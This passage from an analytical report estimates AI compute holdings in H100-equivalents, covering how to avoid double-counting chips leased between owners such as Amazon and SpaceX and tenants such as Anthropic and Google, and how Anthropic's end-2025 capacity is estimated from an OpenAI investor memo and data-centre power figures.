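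The fee of $920 million a month would be a poor basis for estimating the number of GPUs. It comes to about $11.50 per GPU-hour, though it also covers general-purpose processors and memory. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis found that a GB300 rented for $3.96 an hour. Dividing the fee by that price would give about 318,000 GPUs, almost three times the number in the filing.

### Removing the overlap

The table below shows the result of adding tenants' and owners' figures for four groups of chips. All figures are in H100e. The Indiana figure is for the end of 2025 and the others are for 2026. The last row is based on Epoch AI's assumption that Google's GPUs are Blackwells.

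| Chips | Tenant's count | Owner's count | Both added | Counted once, under the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 in Indiana | Anthropic: 470,000 | Amazon: 470,000 | 940,000 | Amazon: 470,000 |
| Colossus 1 | Anthropic: 276,000 | SpaceX: 276,000 | 552,000 | SpaceX: 276,000 |
| Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 in June | Anthropic: 240,000 | SpaceX: 240,000 | 480,000 | SpaceX: 240,000 |
| Google's rental from SpaceX | Google: 278,000 | SpaceX: 278,000 | 556,000 | SpaceX: 278,000 |
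| Total | 1,264,000 | 1,264,000 | 2,528,000 | 1,264,000 |

Epoch AI's rule credits 470,000 H100e to Amazon, 794,000 to SpaceX, and none of these chips to Anthropic or Google. Crediting the users instead would give Anthropic 986,000 and Google 278,000. The total is the same under either rule, as long as the analyst applies the same one to every row.

Counting 1.26 million H100e twice would add only about 3 percent to the roughly 39 million likely to be running worldwide at the end of 2026, but it would distort comparisons between companies much more. For example, Epoch AI put SpaceX's two sites at about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. Subtracting the 516,000 in Anthropic's June agreement and Google's 278,000 would leave SpaceX only about 600,000 for its own AI work.

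### Estimating Anthropic's use from a rival's memo

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Anthropic had not published its capacity. The estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's 1.9 GW.

OpenAI had less information about Anthropic's capacity than about its own, and it may have wanted its rival to look small. Epoch AI allows for this with a wider 90 percent range for Anthropic's IT power, 1.0 to 1.9 GW. The top of that range is 1.9 times the bottom, compared with 1.6 times for OpenAI's disclosure about itself. The lower limit also covers most of the risk that the memo meant facility power, since 1.4 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4 would be 1.0 GW of IT power.

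Epoch AI does not adjust the estimate for bias. The middle of its range is 1.38 GW, almost exactly the memo's figure, so Epoch AI in effect assumes that OpenAI was about equally likely to have guessed too high or too low. A reader who thinks OpenAI understated its rival's capacity has reason to favor the upper half of the range, from 1.19 million to 1.72 million H100e.

The conversion to H100e depends on which chips Anthropic used. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 accounted for about 52 percent of the power and provided 754 H100e per megawatt. It uses 977 for the mix of TPUs and Nvidia GPUs:

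H100e per megawatt = 0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 = 861

Multiplying by 1,377 MW gives 1.19 million chips. The chip mix affects the estimate less than the power figure does. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20 to 80 percent lowers the estimate from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

Amazon's data centers provide a check on the memo's 1.4 GW that doesn't rely on OpenAI. The Indiana campus had over 600 MW of IT power in late 2025. If the Mississippi site was also Anthropic's, its 200,000 H100e would have needed about 265 MW at Trainium2's power draw per H100e. The two sites would then total almost 900 MW, before counting the TPUs and Nvidia GPUs that Anthropic rented, so 1.4 GW is plausible and a figure far below 1 GW is not.

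Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42 percent as much as OpenAI. Taking 42 percent of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would give about 730,000, which is below Epoch AI's whole range. But much of Anthropic's capacity probably arrived late in the year, so the year's spending may understate its year-end capacity. Anthropic also probably paid less per H100e, because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's chips.

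The estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI also differ slightly in what they include. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own clouds, and Epoch AI counts the chips running those models as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for them. These chips made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. The comparable Microsoft chips running OpenAI's models are probably missing from OpenAI's 1.74 million, so the gap between the two companies may have been somewhat wider than estimated.
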